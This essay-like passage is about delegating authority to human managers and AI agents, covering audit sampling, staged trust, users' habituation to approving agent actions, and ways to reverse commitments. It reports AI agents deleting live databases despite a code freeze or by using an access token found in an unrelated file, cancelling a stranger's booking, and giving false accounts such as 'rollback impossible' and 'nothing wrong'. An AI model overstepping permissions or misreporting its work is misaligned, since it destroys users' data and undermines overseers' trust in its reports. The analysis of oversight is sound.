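Another way to judge auditors is by how often they are the first to discover a problem. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members how the frauds they had investigated came to light. The report covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips were the first sign of fraud in 43 percent of cases. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation itself, were the first to find 15 percent, and external auditors 2 percent, although 83 percent of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

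The survey covers only frauds that have been discovered, and an external auditor who would have found a fraud in March isn't counted if a colleague of the fraudster reports it in January. The 2 percent figure therefore doesn't show that external auditors detect only 2 percent of frauds. External audits also have purposes other than finding fraud. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter to the accounts of a large company, so an auditor could do his job well and still miss a fraud of that size.

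The cases are not a random sample either. ACFE received 10,276 responses but could use only 2,402, and it asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated. Internal auditors made up 22 percent of respondents and external auditors 2 percent, which may partly explain why internal audit appears to do so much better. Still, the gap between tips and external audits is probably too wide for these biases to explain fully.

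Fraud is a conflict of interest, so the figures apply only loosely to misunderstandings. All but 11 percent of the frauds involved an attempt at concealment, while a manager who has misunderstood the owner has no reason to hide what he did. That should make his mistakes easier for an auditor to find. But audits can also discourage fraud, because people expect to be caught. Median losses were half as large in organisations that carried out surprise audits, though these organisations may have been more careful in other ways. The prospect of an audit, like a bonus or a threat of punishment, does little to correct an honest misunderstanding.

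Misunderstandings may also prompt fewer tips than fraud does. Employees provided 55 percent of the fraud tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. An employee who sees a colleague stealing knows the employer would object, but one who sees the manager drop two old suppliers may assume the owner asked for it. The suppliers are more likely to complain, so the owner should make sure they can reach her without going through the manager.

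### Sampling the decisions of AI agents

Sampling works well for checking an AI agent that makes many similar decisions. Suppose the owner's purchasing agent places 100,000 orders a year and misreads a rule about safety certificates, so that 5 percent of the orders are wrong. An auditor who knows the rule has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 59 orders. The same sample size would be enough for a million orders, because once the total is large, increasing it hardly changes the sample needed.

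An AI agent's software can also record every order, so an auditor can easily draw a random sample and, after finding one mistake, search for all the others like it. Any other copies of the agent may well have made the same mistake, so the auditor should search their records too.

Sampling is much less useful for rare errors. If 100 of the 100,000 orders are wrong, the auditor would have to read nearly 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. At five minutes each, that would take about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The owner would do better to have him check every order of a kind that could do serious harm and sample only the routine ones.

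The sample should also cover the whole period. If the auditor checks only January's orders and the agent switches to a new model in June, he won't learn how the agent behaves after the switch. Good results on routine orders are also weak evidence of how the agent would handle contract negotiations, which matters if the owner is thinking of giving it more authority.

Sampling fails completely if the auditor shares the agent's misunderstanding. Suppose he also believes that the owner cares only about price. He will then approve every decision to replace a long-standing supplier with a cheaper one, so for these errors d is zero. The chance of finding one is

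1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

however large n is. He could read all 100,000 orders and report that none was wrong. AS 2315 warns of this danger in general terms, noting that an auditor who doesn't recognise errors would be ineffective even if he examined every item. A clean report could leave the owner worse off than having no audit, if it persuades her to stop looking for problems herself.

Auditors are especially likely to share an agent's misunderstanding if they work from the same instruction as the agent, like a code reviewer who has only the specification. An AI system that reviews the orders could also share it.

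A second auditor doesn't necessarily help. If two auditors each miss a random half of the errors, together they will find 75 percent on average. If both miss the same half because they have the same wrong idea of what the owner wants, they will find only 50 percent, no more than one would alone, but their agreement will look like confirmation.

The owner can test an auditor by judging some decisions herself before she sees his verdicts. Suppose she reads 40 orders and objects to eight, and he objected to only two of those eight. He recognised 25 percent of the errors. Eight cases give only a rough estimate of how often he recognises errors, but from the six he missed she can learn which of her wishes he didn't know about. The test works only if the orders contain the facts she cares about. An order that gives only the new supplier's name and price won't remind her that the agent has dropped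 a firm she has bought from for thirty years.

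## How is authority extended in stages?

If the owner wants her agent to negotiate contracts as well as place routine orders, she can let it negotiate one small contract and check the result before she allows it a larger one. Under staged authority like this, a principal gives an agent more discretion step by step as the agent's record grows. Firms, teaching hospitals and investors all do this, but they check different things before each step.

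### Spending limits and probation

In practice, a firm often raises a manager's limit over time, whereas the ceiling in the stock model was the same for every order. The office manager may start with authority to sign orders of up to $1,000, and the owner may raise the limit to $5,000 after a year without trouble. She decides whether to raise it by looking at what he ordered, whether he kept to the budget and whether anyone complained.

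A $1,000 limit clearly caps the loss on a single order, as long as the manager doesn't split a large order into small ones. It is harder to tell whether the limit reduces harm overall, because the owner may sign the larger orders without reading them. To find out, an investigator would have to compare similar managers with different limits. A spending limit also doesn't cover decisions that involve no spending, such as ending both local suppliers' contracts.

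Probation is based on time instead of money. For the first few months, an employer watches a new employee's work and can usually dismiss him more easily than later. At the end, she decides whether to keep him. Probation shortens a bad match only if the problem shows up before the period ends. For example, if a supplier's contract comes up for renewal once a year, a new manager on a six-month probation has an even chance of finishing it before he has handled a renewal.

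### Trainee doctors

Medical schools face a harder version of the problem, because trainees must practise on real patients. Many teachers now divide the work into entrustable professional activities, such as taking a patient's history. *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees* describes these as real professional tasks that learners should be able to do unsupervised by the end of a training phase. A supervisor decides how much oversight the trainee needs for each one. On a scale for paediatric specialists in *Relationship between epa level of supervision with their associated subcompetency milestone levels*, the lowest level is "trusted to observe only", and the next allows the trainee to contribute under direct supervision and coaching.

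How closely a trainee is supervised depends on the task, so she can take histories alone while someone still watches her perform procedures. It also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student who is to interview a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student see her alone and report back, but reconsider if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain.

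Supervisors often make these decisions implicitly, and the needs of a busy clinic influence their choices. In emergency medicine, trainees' autonomy varies widely, according to *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*. Too much autonomy can endanger patients, while too little leaves trainees unprepared to practise alone after they graduate.

There is some evidence that supervisors trust more skilled students to work more independently. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* found that students trusted to work with indirect supervision were mostly rated around competent, and those trusted to work unsupervised were mostly rated around advanced. Trust and ratings matched more closely for activities that students practised often. But a supervisor who likes a student may both rate her highly and trust her, and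 the match doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

The form of supervision also affects which misunderstandings supervisors notice. A supervisor in the room can see that the student never asked what the patient wanted, while one who only hears a report afterwards may mistake the student's guess for the patient's wish.

### Staged venture finance

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, often pay out their money in rounds. Before each round they review the company's progress, and they can refuse to continue. Suppose an investor plans to put $10 million into each of several companies, and 30 percent of them prove hopeless by the first review. If she pays everything at the start and can recover nothing, the hopeless companies cost her an average of $3 million per investment. If she pays $2 million in the first round and then stops funding the hopeless companies, that average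 falls to $600,000.

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 companies and found that investors checked more often where they had more to fear from the people they financed. Monitoring was more frequent in industries with fewer tangible assets, more spending on research, and share values that depended more on future growth. Investors can sell a failed company's machines but not its half-finished research, so they have reason to commit less money between reviews of a research-heavy company.

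These results show that investors behave as though staging protects them, but not how much money it saves. Measuring the savings would require comparing similar companies financed in different ways, because investors choose short rounds for the companies that worry them most. Gompers was studying conflicts of interest, such as a founder who keeps a hopeless project alive for his own benefit, rather than misunderstandings. Staging should still limit the money lost to a misunderstanding, since the investor can stop paying for a product she never wanted, whatever the founder's reason for building it.

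### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has done n tasks, someone has checked them all, and none was wrong. If the true error rate were p, a record this clean would have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, by the formula that auditors use for samples. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 tasks without an error, the agent could therefore still have an error rate of 3 percent. An agent that gets one task in 100 wrong has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without an error.

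The owner could use the bound to set a spending limit. Suppose a wrong order wastes all the money spent on it, and she will accept an expected loss of up to $30 per order. The limit L must then satisfy

L × 3/n ≤ 30, so L ≤ 10n

She could allow orders of up to $1,000 after 100 orders without an error, and up to $10,000 after 1,000. If one of the first 100 were wrong, the bound would rise to about 4.7 percent and the limit would fall to about $640. Few people do this calculation, but it shows roughly how slowly trust should grow if it is based on the record alone.

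All this assumes that earlier and later tasks are drawn at random from the same pile. Staged authority tends to violate this assumption, because each stage is meant to give the agent something new. For example, the manager may never make a mistake when he reorders parts, but misjudge 40 percent of contract renewals because he doesn't know how the owner feels about her suppliers. After 100 clean reorders, she lets him handle renewals too. If these make up a tenth of his decisions, his error rate is now 4 percent, above the bound, and all the errors are in the decisions she cares about most. Larger orders may similarly involve questions that small ones never did.

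### Good salespeople as managers

Promotion is the most familiar kind of staged authority, and it often involves a change of task. According to the half-joking Peter principle, firms promote people who do well until they reach a job they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2018) on sales workers, whose results are easy to measure. The Global Network for Advanced Management (2018) says the data covered more than 53,000 workers at 214 firms, and that about 1,500 of those workers became managers. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 14 percent more likely to be promoted. Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019) gives a smaller sample of about 40,000 workers at 131 firms.

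*The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (NBER, 2018) summarises research that judged new managers by their subordinates' sales. Outstanding sellers were more likely to become managers, but after they were promoted, their subordinates' sales tended to fall.

A firm's promotion rule can produce this pattern even if sales ability and management ability are unrelated in the workforce. Suppose a firm scores each worker out of ten for sales and for management potential, and promotes anyone whose scores total at least ten. A seller with an eight needs only a two for management, while one with a four needs a six, so the best sellers among those promoted will be the worst managers on average. Benson and colleagues concluded that firms favoured current performance over other observable traits that better predicted how well someone would manage.

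Firms may do this deliberately, because the prospect of promotion encourages everyone to sell more. Benson and colleagues could not rule out that this benefit outweighs the harm from worse managers. But if the owner gives a well-meaning AI agent authority over contracts because it excelled at reordering parts, she risks the same mismatch without gaining any extra effort.

### How users widen an agent's permissions

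Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, intervening when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

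The agent also limits its own authority by stopping to ask. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons, and it warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

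In data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Hospital supervisors are meant to do the opposite and watch difficult cases more closely. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

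### Evidence or habit

A chart of rising approvals doesn't show whether users are widening an agent's permissions because of its record or out of habit. A user is following the evidence only if she would have held back had the record been worse.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by studying 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. It rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first to the last tenth of the pooled reviews, but the busiest reviewers may account for much of the last tenth. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply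 become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval rates better than well-founded trust does, because the reviewers whose rates rose most also cut back most on comments. However, a reviewer has less to write about code he accepts, so better code would produce the same pattern. All the agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval, but it analysed the same reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

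An experiment can test oversight better by planting a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers working with the agent were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. By the 3/n rule, up to 6 percent of requests could still be dangerous after 50 harmless ones, which hardly justifies approving the next one unread. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of these requests.

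The same article reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them. Most single actions are probably harmless, which explains part of the gap. A plan also shows how the agent has interpreted the task, so a user can quickly see whether it has misunderstood her. An owner who wants evidence for trusting an agent would therefore learn more from reading a few plans than from approving many single actions.

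Widening authority also slows the collection of new evidence, because only checked tasks count towards n and a user who turns on automatic approval usually checks fewer. If she checks 100 tasks and then lets the next 900 run unchecked, the bound is still 3 percent, although she may feel that she has seen 1,000 successes. She can keep adding to n by checking a random sample of the later tasks.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in a mode where an automatic check replaces most requests for permission. New users on those plans therefore start out trusting the agent this much on the basis of Anthropic's tests, before they have worked with it themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to software already in use.

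### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a more systematic way to tie authority to an agent's record. They distinguish an agent's reputation, a public history of how reliably it has worked, from trust, the level of confidence a particular principal requires for a particular task. An agent with little trust would face compulsory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention.

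Authority would also depend on the task. For routine work that is easy to undo, a trusted agent could hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed, only for that task, and sometimes only after a person approved it. An agent that passed part of its work to another could hand over only the permissions that part required. Monitoring could cover every step or only the final result. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions.

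Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for each kind of work, much as hospitals entrust trainees with one activity at a time. They also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval will stop reading them.

The paper proposes the framework but does not test it. Computer security specialists have long followed one part of it, giving programs only the access they need, and Anthropic's study of paid testers supports another, the warning about too many requests. But the main idea, that agents do less harm when a reputation score sets their authority, remains untested.

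Misunderstandings could also go into the record as successes. In the proposed system, the principal confirms that an agent completed a task "to Specification S", and this becomes part of the agent's reputation. An agent that dropped the owner's local suppliers because its specification mentioned only cost would therefore earn more authority, at least until someone discovered the error. The framework allows the agent's reputation to be updated at that point.

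### When the record should start again

Someone who has worked for a firm for ten years is still recognisably the same person. When a developer replaces the model behind an AI agent, a different system makes the choices, even though the agent's name and permissions may stay the same. To its owner, the agent is then more like a new manager who has read his predecessor's files.

Users don't seem to rebuild their trust from scratch each time a new model comes out. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, growing smoothly across model releases. If most users had withdrawn their trust at each release, the trend would probably show dips. But the trend describes only extreme cases, and some users may have been more careful with new models without affecting it.

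Discarding the whole record whenever the model changes would often be excessive. If the owner needs three months to check 300 tasks and a new model arrives every two months, her agent would never leave the first stage. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two decide differently. Suppose 1,000 tasks without an error indicate that the old version's error rate is at most 0.3 percent, and a comparison on the same orders shows that the versions differ in at most 1 percent of cases. If both limits hold, the new version's error rate is at most 1.3 percent on tasks of that kind. A comparison set up as a test could mislead, though, if a model behaves differently when tested.

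A new tool can make an agent's track record less relevant even when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent has drafted 500 letters to suppliers, and the owner has read each one before sending it. If she then gives the agent an e-mail account so it can send letters itself, she can no longer correct them first. The 500 drafts are still useful evidence if she noted how many she had to change, but not if she remembers only that no supplier complained.

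When the agent takes on a new kind of task, she should count only the past tasks that raised the same questions about what she wants. Her wishes can also change. If the firm runs short of cash, an agent that learned to protect old suppliers may protect them too much.

A developer can also combine the records of thousands of customers. The combined record could quickly show whether a new version tends to leave out freight charges, because every customer wants those counted. It would not show whether the agent understands this owner's attachment to her two suppliers, so she has to judge that from the agent's own record with her.

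## What keeps delegated commitments reversible?

Even an agent with a long clean record will sometimes commit its principal to something she does not want. How much this harms her depends on whether she can reverse it. A commitment is reversible if she can later cancel or undo it with much less harm than leaving it in place would cause. For the owner of the small firm, signing a new supply contract is reversible if she can leave it for a modest fee, but ending a thirty-year relationship with a local supplier may not be.

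### Ways to take a decision back

Some legal and technical devices delay when a decision becomes final. Others let one side leave a commitment early for a fee, undo an error, or remove the agent's power to make more decisions.

A cooling-off period delays the point at which a commitment becomes final. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, an American who buys something for $25 or more from a salesperson at home can usually cancel until midnight on the third business day. The seller has to supply a cancellation form with the contract. If the buyer sends it in time, the seller must refund the money within ten business days and either collect the goods or abandon them, so the seller bears most of the cost. The rule protects only consumers, so the owner would have to negotiate a similar right with her suppliers.

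Escrow also delays finality, because a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has met agreed conditions. The delay is shorter in US share trading, where buyers and sellers normally exchange money and shares one business day after they trade. The trade is already binding, so they can use that time to spot a wrong quantity but not to change their minds.

The US government can end most of its contracts at any time before the work is complete, just because it no longer wants the work. This right is called termination for convenience. An official sends the contractor a written notice of which work must stop and when. The contractor stops, cancels its own orders for that work, and has a year to submit a claim. Under the usual clause for fixed-price contracts, the government pays for finished work, the costs already incurred on unfinished work, and a reasonable profit on what the contractor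 has done, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. Leaving therefore costs more the longer the government waits. Contractors presumably also charge more at the start to cover the risk.

Stock exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades. A broker who notices a trade at a clearly erroneous price generally has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to review it. Officials compare the price with a reference, usually the last sale before the trade, and cancel the trade if the gap is larger than a set percentage. The trader on the other side loses the bargain, and possibly more if he has already resold the shares. An unwise purchase stands if its price is close enough to the reference, which is why most of the trades behind Knight Capital's huge loss in 2012 were not cancelled.

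Software rollback undoes errors by restoring a system to an earlier state. Replit, a company whose AI agent builds applications from plain-language requests, keeps a history of each customer's live database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore the database to a point they choose in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. They lose any data added since then. Restoring the database doesn't change the application's code, so customers who want to roll back both have to restore them separately.

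The owner can also revoke her manager's authority at any time by telling him that he may no longer act for her. She can do this even if she promised not to, although she may then owe him compensation. Revocation prevents further mistakes, but it does not cancel the contracts he has already signed.

### Third parties who relied on the agent

Revoking an agent's authority may not stop the agent from committing the principal to further contracts. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind the principal to a contract the agent had no right to make, if something the principal said or did led the other party to reasonably believe the agent had that right.

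Suppose the owner has told all her suppliers to deal with her manager. On Monday she tells him to sign no more contracts. He thinks she means contracts with new suppliers, so on Tuesday he renews a large steel order. The steel company doesn't know about Monday's conversation, so the renewal probably binds her. She might recover her loss from the manager if he was careless, but few managers could pay for an order that size. To protect herself, she has to tell the suppliers too, because a supplier who knows about the new limit can't reasonably believe that the manager may ignore it.

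The law protects the steel company because the company relied on an impression the owner created. But the owner therefore often loses the right to reverse a decision once someone else has relied on it.

An AI agent is not a legal person, but it can still commit its owner. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. A spending limit that appears only in the agent's private instructions would probably not protect the owner against a supplier who had never seen the limit. The owner can revoke an AI agent's access more reliably than a person's by cancelling its passwords, but she still has to deal with the orders it has already placed.

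### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Recovery can be uncertain even when someone notices the error overnight. In August 2020, the cosmetics company Revlon asked Citibank, which handled payments on its $1.8 billion loan, to pay the lenders some interest. Citibank also mistakenly sent them $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts in *In re* (2022).

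Citibank's software required staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. The manual required them to fill in three fields to do this, but all three people who had to approve the payment believed that one was enough. A final warning said that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The employee who saw it expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

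All three approvers understood what Revlon wanted but were wrong about the software. Because they shared that mistaken belief, three approvals gave no more protection than one.

A routine comparison of accounts revealed the error at about nine the next morning, and Citibank sent its first requests for the money that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, since the loan was not due for three years, many people thought Revlon was insolvent, and the debt was selling for only 20 to 30 percent of its face value. After Citibank sued, the trial court quickly froze the disputed money so that nobody could spend it while the case continued.

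People who receive money by mistake ordinarily have to give it back, as Judge Park notes in *In re* (2022). But New York law has an exception, called discharge for value, that can protect a creditor who receives money he is owed, provided he did not cause the mistake and had no notice of it. In 2021 the trial court applied this exception and let the managers keep the money. The payments had matched what Revlon owed each lender to the penny, and the judge found that the managers had no notice of a mistake.

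According to Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021), the trial court also recommended clear standards for payment notices so that banks could recover from such errors more easily. If a notice always arrived a certain time before the money, a payment without one would look like a mistake.

In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the ruling. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake, and that the exception did not apply because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. None of the managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about a payment that arrived three years early. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that the exception now covers only a very specific set of facts. Citibank settled with all ten managers that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11,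 2020 Wire Transfers*.

Citibank recovered 43 percent of the principal by asking for it. It spent more than two years in court over the rest, and two courts disagreed about whether the bank was entitled to it. Anyone relying on the general rule about mistaken payments could face a similar delay and has a real chance of losing.

### What a way out is worth

Suppose the owner's agent proposes a new supply contract. There is a 70 percent chance that it will suit her and gain her 100, and a 30 percent chance that the agent has misunderstood what she needs and it will lose her 200. If she can't get out of it, the contract is worth

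0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

on average. If she can cancel a bad contract for 20 before it does any other harm, and always notices in time, it is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64

The right to cancel has added 54. But suppose she notices a bad contract in time only half the time. A bad contract then costs her an average of 110, halfway between 20 and 200, and the proposal is worth 37. In general, if d is the chance that she notices in time, it is worth

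10 + 54d

If she never notices, the right to cancel is worth nothing to her. The surgeon described earlier, who misjudged 40 patients and heard about only five of them, had a d of 0.125. At that rate the contract would be worth about 17, not much more than one with no exit.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, whether to develop wild land or preserve it. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of an irreversible step should therefore have to be higher than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value, because the government can act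 on what it learns later.

The owner has a choice like the government's if she can wait before signing. Suppose waiting a few months would show her whether the contract is good, but would reduce the gain from a good one by 15. The table gives the average value of signing now and of waiting, for this contract and for a riskier one that has an even chance of being bad.

| What she does | 30% chance that the contract is bad | 50% chance that the contract is bad |
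|---|---|---|
| Signs with no way out | 10 | −50 |
| Signs, can cancel for 20, notices half the time | 37 | −5 |
| Signs, can cancel for 20, always notices | 64 | 40 |
| Waits until she knows, then decides | 59.5 | 42.5 |

Signing the safer contract at once is slightly better than waiting if the owner always notices, but much worse if she notices only half the time. The riskier contract is more dangerous because an owner who overestimates her vigilance may sign it expecting to gain 40, but lose 5 on average. A right to cancel can therefore leave her worse off by encouraging her to accept contracts she would otherwise have refused.

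Cancelling also has to work when she tries it. Citibank got back 43 percent of the money by asking. If she always noticed a bad contract but managed to cancel it only 43 percent of the time, the safer contract would be worth about 33.

A deadline reduces d further. Suppose a certain kind of mistake takes 20 days on average to discover, with the same chance of discovery each day. A customer with 7 days of database history would discover 30 percent of such mistakes before the deadline, and one with 28 days would discover 75 percent. An owner choosing between two exits should therefore consider how long her agent's misunderstandings usually take to surface, because a free exit that lasts three days could be worth less to her than an expensive one that lasts a year.

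### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. By the company's own account, SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

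The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so it may have been guessing. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data even though a backup existed. A principal should therefore check with the provider as well as the agent before deciding that something is gone.

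The agent had been warned explicitly, eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. An AI system's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the agent misread the state of the database and was trying to repair it.

The backup saved the data, but a permission limit would have prevented the loss. The application used one database for both testing and live records, and the agent could change it freely. The freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced. Replit then gave each application a separate test database and restricted the agent to it by default. It also introduced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this amounted to a true code freeze.

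### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident in April 2026. An agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

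The agent should not have had the power to delete volumes. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, quotes the founder's explanation that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. His company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. This is like an owner giving her manager a key to the stationery cupboard without knowing that it also opens the safe.

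The hosting company, Railway, already made some deletions reversible. When a person deleted a volume from its dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, as its employee Abdelwahab explains. But the agent sent its command through another interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway had put the protection in the dashboard because people mostly used that. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used (Railway, 2026).

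For about a day, the loss looked severe. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported that the newest usable copy was three months old and that the founder was helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway then restored everything from separate disaster backups it kept offsite. According to Leib, this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive heard from the founder, while the whole disruption lasted about 30 hours. Most of the delay therefore came from reaching someone who knew the backups existed and could use them.

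### Backups, dry runs and permissions

Other reports from 2026 suggest that a backup helps most when the agent can't reach it. In November, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which kept older versions outside Claude's reach. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* describes a developer who lost the contents of his main drive after switching off the agent's permission checks. He restored about 98 percent of the data from daily backups.

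In other cases, recovery was incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of an entire television season. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup, so the AI agent's role is in dispute. The raw footage survived, so the loss is reversible, but hundreds of people may have to spend months editing it again.

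CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) reports that an agent clearing temporary files for a Windows user began deleting his personal files because of an error in its command. He tried to stop it and received a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued, lasting about 50 minutes in all. The agent then checked that folders such as Documents still existed and concluded that nothing was wrong, although they were empty. The user permanently lost most of the 116 gigabytes deleted. Late detection was part of the problem, since checking the folders' contents during those 50 minutes could have saved many of the files.

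A dry run might have prevented some of these losses. In a dry run, the software lists what a command would do without doing it, and someone reads the list before allowing the command to run. The list has to include the facts that would reveal a mistake. Cross mentions an agent that deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds after its user had told it to change only a test copy. A link between folders had led it outside the copy. A list of the files' true locations would have exposed this, but a list of only their names might not have. Similarly, the warning at Citibank failed because it left out the amount.

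These cases can't show how often agents destroy data or how often people recover it, because most became public through a user's complaint, several depend on that user's account, and nobody has counted the tasks that went well. They are better evidence about which protections worked. An agent with access only to test data could not have deleted Replit's or PocketOS's live databases, no matter what it misunderstood. Backups could help even if nobody had foreseen the particular mistake, but only where someone had kept them where the agent couldn't reach them and knew how to use them.

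Deleted data is also unusually easy to recover, since people soon notice that it's missing and a copy is as good as the original. But the owner may not hear for months that the agent has dropped her local suppliers, and restoring their file would not restore their goodwill. Life.ru describes an agent whose user had asked it to book a session at an Australian gym. The agent cancelled a stranger's booking to move its user up the queue, and then could not give the stranger his place back, which no backup of the user's own files could have fixed.

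## What happens when agents act faster than people can check?

An owner can cancel a bad contract only after she finds it, and a fast agent may sign hundreds more while she looks. Researchers have mostly measured asking, reviewing and sampling separately. A calculation that combines all three shows how much protection is left when the agent speeds up but its reviewers keep working at the same pace.

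### The same error rates at a hundred times the speed

Suppose the office manager makes 20 decisions a day and misreads what the owner wants in 2 percent of them. He clears up half of these misreadings by asking her. A colleague reviews all his work and finds 60 percent of the errors that remain. The number of errors left each day is

N × m × (1 − a) × (1 − cd)

where N is the number of decisions, m is the share he misreads, a is the share of misreadings he resolves by asking, c is the share of decisions that someone checks, and d is the detection rate. For the manager this comes to 0.08, or one uncorrected error every two and a half weeks.

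Now suppose an AI agent with the same rates makes 2,000 decisions a day, while reviewers can still check only 20.

| Per day | Manager, all decisions checked | AI agent, 20 decisions checked | AI agent, all decisions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Misread | 0.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Left after asking | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Found by reviewers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Uncorrected | 0.08 | 19.88 | 8 |

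The AI agent leaves about 250 times as many errors. A factor of 100 comes from doing 100 times as much work, and the owner might accept that, since Hanson expected losses to grow in proportion to the agent's work. The remaining factor of 2.5 arises because nearly all the work now goes unreviewed. The reviewers would notice no difference, because they find as many errors a day as before.

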